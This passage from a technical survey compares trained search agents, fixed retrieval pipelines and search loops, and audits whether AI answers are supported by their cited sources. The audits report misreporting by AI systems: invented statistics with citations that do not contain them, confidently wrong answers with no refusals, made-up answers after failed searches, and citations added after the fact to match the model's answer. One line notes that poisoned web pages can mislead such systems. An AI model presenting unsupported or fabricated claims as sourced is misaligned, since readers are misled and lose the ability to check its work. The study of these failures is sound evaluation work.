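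| Method | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched although it knew the answer | Redundant searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 50.2% | 2.94 | 100% | 15.4% |
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% | 18.9% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100% | 19.5% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% | 6.3% |

HiPRAG rewards individual steps, yet it searched on every question the model could have answered without searching. The model probably just guessed correctly on some of the questions counted as known, so the third measure may slightly overstate the unnecessary searching.

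#### Penalizing only the needless searches

When Tang and colleagues tried to remedy this by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each search, the model began to avoid searches it needed, and training collapsed around step 250. A fixed rule about which questions need a search also becomes outdated during training. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

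SAAS (self-aware reinforcement learning for agentic search) checks what the current model knows by having it attempt each training question eight times, four with a search engine and four without.

- If at least two of the attempts without search are right, the question needs no search, and every search costs 0.05.
- If none of those is right but at least one attempt with search is, the question needs searching. The fewest searches in any right attempt is taken as enough, and only searches beyond that number cost 0.05 each.
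- In all other cases there is no penalty.

For example, if one correct attempt used two searches and another used four, the second attempt's reward drops from 1 to 0.90. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so a model cannot gain by giving up early. It starts only after accuracy has stopped improving, so the model first learns to use the search engine. Without this delay, the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 45.8% to 40.9%.

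At 7 billion parameters, SAAS cut searches by two-thirds compared with the answer-only reward and reduced accuracy by 1.5 points. Accuracy fell mainly on multi-hop questions, from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA and from 25.3% to 22.6% on MuSiQue. On TriviaQA, searches dropped from 2.26 to 0.56 per question with no loss of accuracy. MuSiQue questions all need at least two facts, but SAAS averaged only 1.30 searches on them, so it probably sometimes stopped too soon. It still searched on nearly half of the questions that the model could answer alone.

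### Several queries at once

Most of these agents send one query at a time, so a badly worded query wastes a step. Liu and colleagues trained a 2026 system, MultiSearch, to write three queries per step and run them in parallel. The queries may rephrase the request, add related terms or split the question into parts. A program removes duplicate passages, and the model merges the relevant facts into a note before it continues reasoning.

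The reward is the F1 score of the answer, plus 0.1 if the model averages more than two queries per step and 0.1 if a merged note contains the reference answer. Both bonuses require an answer that is at least partly right. Making extra queries is much easier than answering correctly, so the query bonus dominated early training when the rewards were added directly. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them raised the average EM of a 3-billion-parameter model from 38.4 to 41.6.

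Liu and colleagues also removed the parts of this model one at a time.

| Version | Average EM |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 41.6 |
| Without either bonus | 39.7 |
| Also without merged notes | 38.6 |
| Also with one query per step | 37.4 |

Parallel queries alone added only 1.2 points. They retrieve more of the information needed for a comparison question, where the two lookups are independent, but they cannot replace a second step when one query must include a name from another's results.

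MultiSearch's best average scores were 42.2 with 3 billion parameters and 44.5 with 7 billion. Its paper compares the 7-billion score with 35.0 for the GRPO version of Search-R1, which started from a model without instruction training. The PPO version scored 43.1, so the gain over that version is only 1.4 points. Small differences between these systems deserve caution. Liang and colleagues list AutoRefine at 45.5 with 7 billion parameters, but Liu and colleagues got an average of 43.4 using its public code. That gap is larger than several of the improvements reported in the 2026 papers.

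### Harder browsing tests and better tools

Search-R1 and the agents that built on it were trained and tested on questions that need at most a few facts from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Search-R1 allowed four actions per question, and IG-Search and SAAS allowed five searches. Real research on the web can take many more. BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests this kind of research with questions whose short answers are easy to check but very hard to find. BrowseComp-Plus pairs questions from BrowseComp with a fixed collection of web pages, so every system searches the same text.

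Changing the software around a model can raise its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus without any new training. In An and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, rewritten tools and instructions raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 nano by nearly seven points, to 78.4%. OpenAI has since superseded this small model, so the strongest current models probably score higher.

A fixed collection leaves out some of the difficulties of the live web, such as pages that change or disappear. It also makes an agent less likely to find a page that discusses the benchmark and gives the answer, the same leakage problem that complicated RETRO's results.

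## Fixed pipelines and search loops compared on accuracy, cost and stability

A developer can add retrieval to a language model with a fixed pipeline, which puts every question through the same steps, or with a search loop, in which the model reads each result and decides whether to search again. Researchers often call the loop "agentic RAG". Most of the trained agents above were compared with one another or with a single search by an untrained model, so those results don't show how a loop compares with a well-built pipeline. Several studies published in 2026 tested loops and pipelines on the same questions.

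### A pipeline and an agent with the same job

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compares three systems. The baseline searches once with the user's question. The pipeline adds a router that decides whether the question needs a search, a rewriter that replaces the question with a short passage resembling an answer, and a re-ranker that reorders the 20 best documents. The agent's only tool is search, and at each turn its model either searches with any query or answers.

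The questions came from Natural Questions, FEVER, a set of finance questions, and a forum on English grammar, where the task is to find earlier posts with the same question.

| Test | Data | Baseline | Pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching only when necessary (F1) | Finance | 66.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Searching only when necessary (F1) | Grammar forum | 66.7 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Searching only when necessary (F1) | FEVER | 66.7 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
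| Query rewriting (NDCG@10) | Average of all four | 50.3 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Refining the results (NDCG@10) | Finance and grammar forum | 45.5 | 49.5 | 43.9 |

In the test of when to search, half the questions suited the collection, and GPT-4o wrote the other half on unrelated subjects. F1 here combines recall, the share of suitable questions for which a system searched, with precision, the share of its searches that were for suitable questions.

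The agent did best on finance and grammar, which are easy to recognize as subjects, and unlike the router it needed no example questions. On FEVER it did worse than a system that always searches, because it skipped too many searches. It searched for only 49.3% of the FEVER claims that called for it. Together with an F1 of 64.6, that implies a precision of about 94%, and searches for only about 3% of the unrelated questions. These figures contradict Ferrazzi and colleagues' explanation that the agent often searched when it should not have. FEVER's claims are about general facts, so the model probably answered from memory, even though its prompt warned that its knowledge might be out of date.

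NDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain) measures how high the relevant documents rank within the first ten results. A document with relevance l at position i contributes (2^l − 1) / log₂(1 + i), and the total is divided by the highest possible total. If a question has one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0 when it is outside the top ten. The table shows scores multiplied by 100.

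Most of the agent's advantage in rewriting came from Natural Questions, where it scored 51.7 to the pipeline's 43.9. On the finance and grammar questions, both systems' rewrites did slightly worse than the user's original wording.

In the refinement test, the pipeline could re-rank its results and the agent could search again. The agent did so in only 10% of cases, and on average 53% of the documents it then retrieved were the same as before. It scored below even the baseline, so a loop doesn't replace a re-ranker. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest putting a re-ranker inside the loop but did not test this.

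The pipeline also gave better final answers to the finance questions with most model sizes. With the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a judge model accepted 90.9% of the pipeline's answers and 87.3% of the agent's. With 32 billion parameters, the figures were 95.5% and 91.8%. Only the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did better as an agent.

These datasets average one to three relevant documents per question, and few of their questions require finding one fact before searching for the next. The study therefore provides good evidence about everyday lookups but little about multi-hop questions.

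### Questions that one page can answer

Extra searches can make an answer more complete without finding the right page more often. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied an agent at Adobe that answers questions about product documentation. They paired each of 739 questions with a page that answers it, and compared the agent with a version that searches once.

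| Measure | One search | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right page among those retrieved | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| Correctness of claims | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Support for claims in the retrieved documents | 95.7% | 82.9% |
| Completeness of the answer | 74.4% | 97.0% |

The agent covered far more of what users asked but supported its claims less well. It may suit users who need an overview better than those who need a single reliable setting or price. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the team did not check its grades against human ones.

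*Evaluating RAG approaches for Question Answering* (Agosti, D'Errico and colleagues, 2026), a smaller academic study, compares six kinds of system on 180 questions about four PDF documents. Its quality score, from 0 to 1, combines a language model's grades for the relevance of the answer, the relevance of the retrieved text and the support for the answer. The table gives the best version of each design.

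| Type of question | Plain single search | Best fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts such as names and dates | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| General concepts | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Mixed questions and comparisons | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

For facts, the best pipeline searched a graph of names and the relations between them. For the other two types, the best one retrieved small chunks and added the surrounding text. The agent could choose among pipelines of the same kinds, but this did not help. The comparison slightly favours the pipelines, because it sets the best of ten pipeline versions against the best of three agent versions. But even a plain single search, which also had three versions, beat the agent on two of the three types.

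### Questions that need several documents

Search loops do much better when the answer is spread over several articles. *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna et al., 2024) introduced FRAMES, 824 questions that each need 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, and tested Gemini 1.5 Pro under five conditions. One question is who won the Oscar for costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won for best actor.

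| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No documents | 40.8% |
| Two articles from one BM25 search | 45.2% |
| Four articles from one BM25 search | 47.4% |
| Articles from five rounds of searching | 66% |
| All the articles that the question needs | 72.9% |

A single search that retrieved four articles found only 15% of the necessary ones. The first version of the loop found only about 52% after five rounds, because the model wrote similar queries and "never corrects itself" after going in a wrong direction. The team then gave the model examples of good query sequences and told it to reason step by step and not repeat queries. The best version also retrieved ten articles per query instead of two, or up to 250 per question, so part of its gain may come from retrieving more articles. A single search that returned a similar number of articles would have been a fairer baseline.

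In June 2026, Google used the same questions to test a search loop that it sells to companies. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system in which one component plans the searches and another rewrites the question into several queries. A third compares the retrieved text and a draft answer with the original question, using the sufficient-context check that Joren and colleagues developed. If something is missing, this component records what is missing and the system searches for it.

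A user might ask which of the two most-watched television finales ran longer. A search for viewing figures would identify *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers* but might not return their running times. If the system checks the results and finds the times missing, it can search for them and answer that *M\*A\*S\*H* ran 52 minutes longer.

The system searched 2,676 PDF documents, mixed with three unrelated collections, and answered 90.1% of the questions correctly. Google reports an improvement of up to 34% over its standard RAG product on factuality tests. Rashtchian and Juan also report that response times differed by no more than 3% on average between the loop on one collection and the loop on four. This figure doesn't measure how much longer a loop takes than a single search.

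The 90.1% is higher than the 72.9% that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached in 2024 with every necessary article in its prompt. Better searching cannot explain a gain over a model that already had the articles, so much of the progress must come from newer models that read and calculate better. About 80% of the 2024 model's errors with all the articles were in arithmetic, reading tables or converting the final result. Google's collection also has only about three documents per question, which suggests it contains mostly articles the questions need, whereas Krishna and colleagues searched a full copy of Wikipedia.

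Search loops also work better on long documents, even when a question concerns only one of them. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft whose model can search a company's files, look for a phrase within one file and open the file at a chosen line. On FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings that average 143 pages, the system answered 92.0% correctly. The same model answered 94.0% correctly when given the correct pages. The paper lists traditional RAG at 24.24%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 150 gives that figure, so it may come from a different experiment.

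The baseline also matters in their other main result. On BRIGHT, a set of hard questions from the StackExchange forums, the loop ranked a needed document first far more often than a single search with the same search engine, with recall at rank 1 of 49.6% against 8.4%. But the best separate dense retriever reached 27.8% with one search, so a better retriever alone might have provided nearly half the gain.

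### How errors multiply, and how recovery changes the sum

Each additional step adds a chance of error. If a question takes three steps, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and the answer is right only when all three succeed, the system answers 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of such questions correctly. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) gives figures of 59% for five steps and 35% for ten.

The same multiplication applies to a pipeline with several steps in a row, but a loop can detect a bad result and try again. If it repairs a wrong step with probability c, the success rate of a step rises from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × c.

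| Probability of repairing a wrong step | Success per step | Three steps | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 50% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Repair is worth most on long chains, but a check can also reject steps that were right. If it spoils a right step with probability b, the success rate of a step with an original accuracy of p is

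p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × c

With p at 0.9, c at 0.5 and b at only 0.05, per-step accuracy is 0.905, and the three-step system's accuracy is 74% instead of 86%. Right steps outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a small rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit of catching half the mistakes.

Wrong steps are also hard to notice. *THOR* (2026) gives the example of asking which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. If the first step picks someone connected with the film instead of J. R. R. Tolkien, every later step can be correct for that person, and no single step looks wrong. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a system that searched for the wrong television network, repeated the same useless search four times and then made up an answer. When a trained checker scored each step, the system dropped the wrong network and found the date it needed. Yao and colleagues had seen similar loops when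 they classified ReAct's errors.

When a first search fails, trying a substantially different query seems to help more than slightly rewording it. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, a 2026 study of agents searching document collections, found that the more effective agents do this. Of the 3,273 agent errors it analyzed, the study attributed 35.7% to finding the wrong document, 23.0% to finding the right document but the wrong page, 28.8% to misreading the right page and 12.6% to refusing to answer.

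*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested whether models can recover from their own wrong answers. The study took BrowseComp-Plus questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, put the wrong answer into the conversation and had the model try again. When the prompt included passages containing the right answer, the open-weight model Nemotron was 16.1 points less accurate if its own confident mistake came before the passages.

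In a separate test with 25 or 26 questions per model, the researchers placed the page with the answer at the top of the first search results. The agents often left it unopened, so a search loop can fail even after it finds the right source. When the researchers instead put the decisive passage in the prompt, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with a passage that did not settle the question. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the recall of pages with the answer by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error.

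### Stopping too early or too late

A search loop has to judge when it has enough evidence, which models do poorly, whereas a fixed pipeline stops where its programmer decided it should. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) followed Search-R1, the search agent described above, through 200 HotpotQA questions. Before each search, Luo had a model answer from the passages collected so far, without showing the result to the agent. In 143 of 523 cases (27.3%), that answer was already right when the agent searched again.

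Most of these extra searches only wasted time, but on 10 of the 200 questions the agent could have answered correctly earlier and ended with a wrong answer. Stopping at the ideal moment would have raised exact match from 46.5% to 51.5%, or could have removed a quarter of the searches without changing the score.

A fixed limit on the number of searches came close to the agent's own judgement.

| Searches allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
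|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 18.5% | 34.0% | 43.0% | 46.0% | 47.0% |

The gains from extra rounds of retrieval shrink quickly on HotpotQA because its questions need two articles. In *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026), two rounds gave 95% of the improvement that five rounds gave on 5,000 HotpotQA questions. A pipeline with two searches is therefore hard to beat on questions like these.

Luo also trained a small model to stop the agent once it had enough evidence. On 800 other questions, the model removed only 3.7% of the searches and lowered exact match by 0.6 points. It stopped the agent early 69 times, and in 27 of those cases (39%) the agent did not yet get the right answer from the evidence it had.

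Pagadala and colleagues saw the opposite failure. With the decisive passage already in its prompt, Nemotron used up all its searches and gave no answer in 19 of 51 attempts. Weaker models may also give up, and GPT-4.1 Nano refused to answer 48.2% of the questions in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept searching after judging their own results useless, and instructions did not solve the problem. Permission to stop made one model, Qwen3-8B, stop earlier, but it did so whether or not its evidence was good. Telling agents their step limit made them stop at that limit.

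A larger retrieval budget can even lower accuracy. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026) raised Llama 3.1 8B's budget for retrieving evidence on medical questions from 20 to 30 units. The model then used 27.0 units instead of 18.4, and its F1 fell from 60 to 56. Training can add to the problem, since the rewards that Tang and colleagues studied encouraged models to search more than necessary.

### Tokens and waiting time

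Ferrazzi and colleagues conclude that an agent costs up to 3.6 times as much as a pipeline. That figure is the average ratio of input tokens on the grammar forum, and the ratio on the finance questions was 2.7. Each search adds documents that the model has to read again at the next turn. The agent also wrote 1.7 to 1.8 times as much text and took about 1.5 times as long. It was limited to three turns, and longer searches would cost more.

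In Microsoft's comparison, the search loop used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search on BRIGHT and 7.8 times as many on FinanceBench, where it used about 115,000 per question against 15,000. The extra expense is easier to justify for a financial analyst's question about a 143-page filing than for an employee's question about office opening hours.

Most of the delay comes from the language model. In Ferrazzi and colleagues' pipeline, retrieval took at most 5% of the time and re-ranking at most 2%, while rewriting the query and writing the answer took nearly all the rest. *LatentRAG* (2026) found that search loops spend most of their time generating thoughts and queries. A faster model or shorter reasoning would therefore speed up a slow agent much more than a faster index would. *Archi* (2026), a report on an assistant for the CMS particle physics experiment at CERN, found the usual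 trade-off, with the agent giving better answers than a single search but taking longer.

### Different answers to the same question

Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so an agent may search differently each time a user asks the same question. Gupta and colleagues ran each of their 739 questions ten times. The agent retrieved the right page in all ten runs for 50.9% of the questions, in only some runs for 18.5%, and in none for about 31%. A single run would have given a score of about 61.5% without showing how much the results varied between runs.

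The ten runs give 45 pairs of answers per question. In about a quarter of all pairs, the two answers differed in meaning. Gupta and colleagues traced each of these 8,092 pairs to the first step where the runs differed.

| Where the two runs first differed | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The searches | 43.9% |
| The wording of the answer, after the same searches | 18.0% |
| The reasoning | 17.0% |
| The number of rounds | 12.2% |
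| The choice of tool or collection | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common single cause was the number of queries the agent sent at once in its first round, which accounted for 20.1% of the pairs. A pipeline that always sends the same query avoids this, but it can still word its answer differently each time. In 185 pairs, the agent's two runs followed the same steps and then made directly contradictory claims.

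Setting the model's temperature to zero reduces randomness by making it choose the most probable token every time. In *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) found that this cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%. They also found that, for the same number of tokens, testing more questions gives a more precise comparison of two systems than repeating the same ones. Gupta and colleagues' advice to repeat runs still applies, because more questions improve the estimate of average accuracy but only repetition shows whether a user who asks twice will get the same answer.

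### Sending each question to the design that suits it

On this evidence, a pipeline with a good re-ranker is the better choice when one page probably contains the answer, when the collection covers a narrow subject, or when answers must be quick and repeatable. A loop is worth its cost when one fact leads to the next, when the answer draws on many documents, or when the relevant line is deep inside a long file. A company that receives both kinds of question can run both systems. Suresh and colleagues send complex questions to the loop and simple ones to ordinary RAG. They describe the early results as good but give no figures.

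The saving depends on the mix of questions. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), Adaptive-RAG's classifier sent 9% of questions to the model's memory, 53% to a single search and 38% to a loop. With the response times given earlier (0.35, 3.08 and 27.18 seconds), the average is about 12 seconds, less than half the time needed to use the loop for every question. The loop still accounts for 86% of that average, so a router that mistakenly sends easy questions to it soon loses the saving. The survey concludes that researchers have yet to build a router that both uses fewer resources than the searches it avoids and is right more often than one rule for every question.

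## Whether the final answer is supported by its sources

Most of the comparisons above scored answers against a reference answer. Users have no reference answer and can only check the sources that the system cites. WebGPT attached quoted references to its answers in 2021, and AI search products now put links after many of their sentences. Researchers check whether the linked sources support the text, one claim at a time.

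### Checking an answer claim by claim

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that later audits also use. Citation recall is the share of claims about the outside world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

Suppose a system describes the invented Halden bridge in four claims.

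| Claim in the answer | Cited pages | What the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| Ida Moll designed the Halden bridge. | Page 1 | Page 1 names Moll as the designer. |
| Moll was born in Aarhus. | Page 1 | Page 1 has nothing about Moll's birth. |
| The bridge is built of steel and granite. | Pages 2 and 3 | Page 2 mentions only steel, and page 3 only granite. |
| Cars can cross the bridge. | None | – |

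Two of the four claims, the first and third, have full support, so citation recall is 50%. The answer cites page 1 twice, for a total of four citations. Pages 2 and 3 each support only half of the third claim, but Liu and colleagues count such citations as correct when together they support the whole claim and neither does so alone. Three of the four citations are therefore correct, so citation precision is 75%.

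A system needs both high citation precision and high citation recall. It could get perfect precision by citing one page for one claim that the page clearly supports and leaving everything else uncited, or high recall by citing dozens of pages after every sentence.

Both measures test faithfulness to the cited sources, not factual accuracy. If the system had cited the outdated 2015 guidebook for the fourth claim, recall would have risen to 75% and precision to 80%, even though the claim is false.

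### AI search engines and legal tools

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Trained annotators read the cited pages and rated how helpful each answer seemed on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived helpfulness |
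|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the engines' answers. The engine with the least accurate citations also seemed the most helpful, and the correlation between citation precision and helpfulness was −0.96, though it rests on just four engines. Liu and colleagues think this is because engines that copy from their sources cite more accurately but give less helpful answers. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution that its sources supported but that did not answer the question.

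Lawyers have to cite an authority for each point, so a false citation matters as much to them as a false statement. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study of legal research tools, therefore counts an answer as a hallucination if it contains incorrect information or wrongly claims that a source supports a point. The team wrote and registered more than 200 legal queries before the test, then reviewed every answer by hand. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate tool, with 65% of its answers correct. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research got 42% right and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools.

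The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested a simpler skill in February 2025 and reported the results in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). Its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and their error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

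ChatGPT named the wrong article 134 times out of 200, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined. Grok 3 gave links that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok answered more queries correctly than the free ones, but also more incorrectly, because they declined less often. Few people use a search tool this way, and the team ran each query once, so the test is better evidence of invented links and unwarranted confidence than of how often everyday answers are wrong.

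Later in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested more realistic questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news, such as why the US bombed Yemen, and graded 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. The sourcing problems included claims that the cited page did not support and missing or uncheckable sources.

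Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In one answer, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a satirical segment on Radio France, but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The graders worked for the organizations whose reporting the assistants were using, which may have made them stricter than ordinary readers. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with significant problems was 37%, down from 51% in a similar test it had run some months before.

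### Deep-research reports

Deep-research systems search the web many times and write a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that do not exist from real sources that do not support the claim. These two failures need different checks. *ReportBench* (2025) gives an example of the first. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system that counts bus passengers from video and cited a broken link.

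*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the second by putting 303 questions to nine systems, some in ordinary search mode and some in deep-research mode. A language model split each answer into statements and checked each statement against every source the system listed. The table gives the deep-research results from August 2025. Its middle column covers only statements relevant to the question, and its last column is the same as citation precision.

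| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The most extreme figures are somewhat doubtful. A Perplexity report averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and three or four of the citations were accurate. That is consistent with 97.5% of the relevant statements lacking support only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements. The judge's decisions also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 on 100 examples). GPT-5's lead over the others is too large for these problems to explain.

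A working link is weak evidence that the linked page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on questions from a set of 130, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the claim. Five of the models are shown here.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
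|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who skims a linked page will nearly always find the right subject and may not notice that the specific number or date is missing. GPT-5.4 did worse on support than the older GPT-5.2, so answers from newer models are not necessarily better supported.

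Other tests give much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep-research system to 94% for Claude with search. Part of the difference between tests probably comes from their rules for matching citations to claims. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a citation intended for one sentence can count as several failures. Scores from different audits are therefore not comparable, though rankings within one audit are more informative.

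### Citations attached after the fact

A citation can pass every check above even if the model never used the source. The model may answer from its parametric memory and then look for a passage that fits. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany, and one passage states that it is Berlin while another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model already knows the answer and cites the first passage, the result looks like an answer taken from it. The model may also cite the second passage only because it contains the word "Berlin".

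Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for support afterwards. Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model that reads the passages first does the same, using Command R+, which Cohere trained to give cited answers.

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement and paste them at the end of a passage that does not support it.
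3. The model answers again. If it now cites the altered passage for the same statement, it was probably matching words instead of using the content.

When the altered passage came from a random document, Command R+ cited it in 12% of the cases where it repeated the statement. The rate was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found a lower rate in a later test with a different model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For a given claim in an answer, the researchers pasted four words into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited for that claim. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode,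 the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

The citation moved in this way for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on a dataset of web text. Without the pasted words, the model almost never cited the altered passage for the claim.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, including Search-R1. On Natural Questions, their rates were 12.8% to 14.7%, about the same as the original model's. One agent, R-Search, did significantly worse on the web dataset, at 5.9%. The training rewards do not depend on citations, so citing the wrong passage does not lower an agent's reward. However, the agents could not search during this test, and its sample was too small to detect differences of a few points.

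Pasted words can also make the test ambiguous. If a passage contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the", a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably treat that passage as evidence. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this happened.

A correct citation helps a reader verify a claim even if the model added it after writing the answer. But a citation added this way misleads someone who maintains the index, because an answer that came from the model's weights may not change when they correct the cited document. It can also hide a conflict, since a model that searches for a passage to match its answer may overlook one that contradicts it.

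### Whether a longer search improves support

Searching again should help when the first search misses the evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that generative search engines write unsupported sentences when the retrieved pages do not answer the question. Citations fully supported 63.4% of the statements that needed them on Google queries with a short answer in Wikipedia, but 44.3% on the All Souls essay questions. More searching can also find a second source to check against the first. IRCoT, which searches repeatedly, produced fewer false statements than a single search did.

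In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit, 58.9% of GPT-5's relevant statements had no support from any listed source in ordinary search mode, compared with 12.5% in deep-research mode. Its citation accuracy rose from 31.4% to 79.1%. Deep-research mode did not help the other companies' products. YouChat and Perplexity left between 23% and 47% of relevant statements unsupported in ordinary search mode, but 74.6% and 97.5%, respectively, in deep-research mode. YouChat's deep-research reports listed 57 sources on average and cited only a third of them.

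Onweller and colleagues varied the length of the search by limiting the number of tool calls, such as searches, that a model could make. The table shows the share of citations whose page supported the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

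The cited pages were on topic in at least 92% of cases throughout, so the models were still finding suitable pages but reporting them less accurately. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Another possible reason is that a model with two tool calls writes a short report with a few simple claims. A longer report could contain more supported claims even if their share is lower, but a reader would also have more unsupported ones to find.

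Reading more of the open web also exposes a system to pages that someone has planted or poisoned to mislead it.

#### Summaries of summaries

Many deep-research systems divide the work among several models, called agents. Some summarize web pages, others combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on.

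Researchers audited three open-source systems that ranked at the top of the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard. On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model than the others' orchestrators. They then traced each unsupported sentence back through the agents' inputs and outputs to find where the error began. The language model that did the tracing agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences.

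In AI-Q, a sentence counts as an error if it does not follow from the text the agent received, or if its citations are missing or incomplete. Extracts that an agent copied from a single page were wrong 3.8% of the time. Summaries that combined several pages had errors in 62.0% of the sampled sentences, and the notes written from those summaries had errors in 70.8%. The orchestrator had errors in 30.9% of its sentences, but 84.7% of the errors in the final report originated with it. Most of these were citation mistakes, but about three in ten were statements that its notes did not support. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it.

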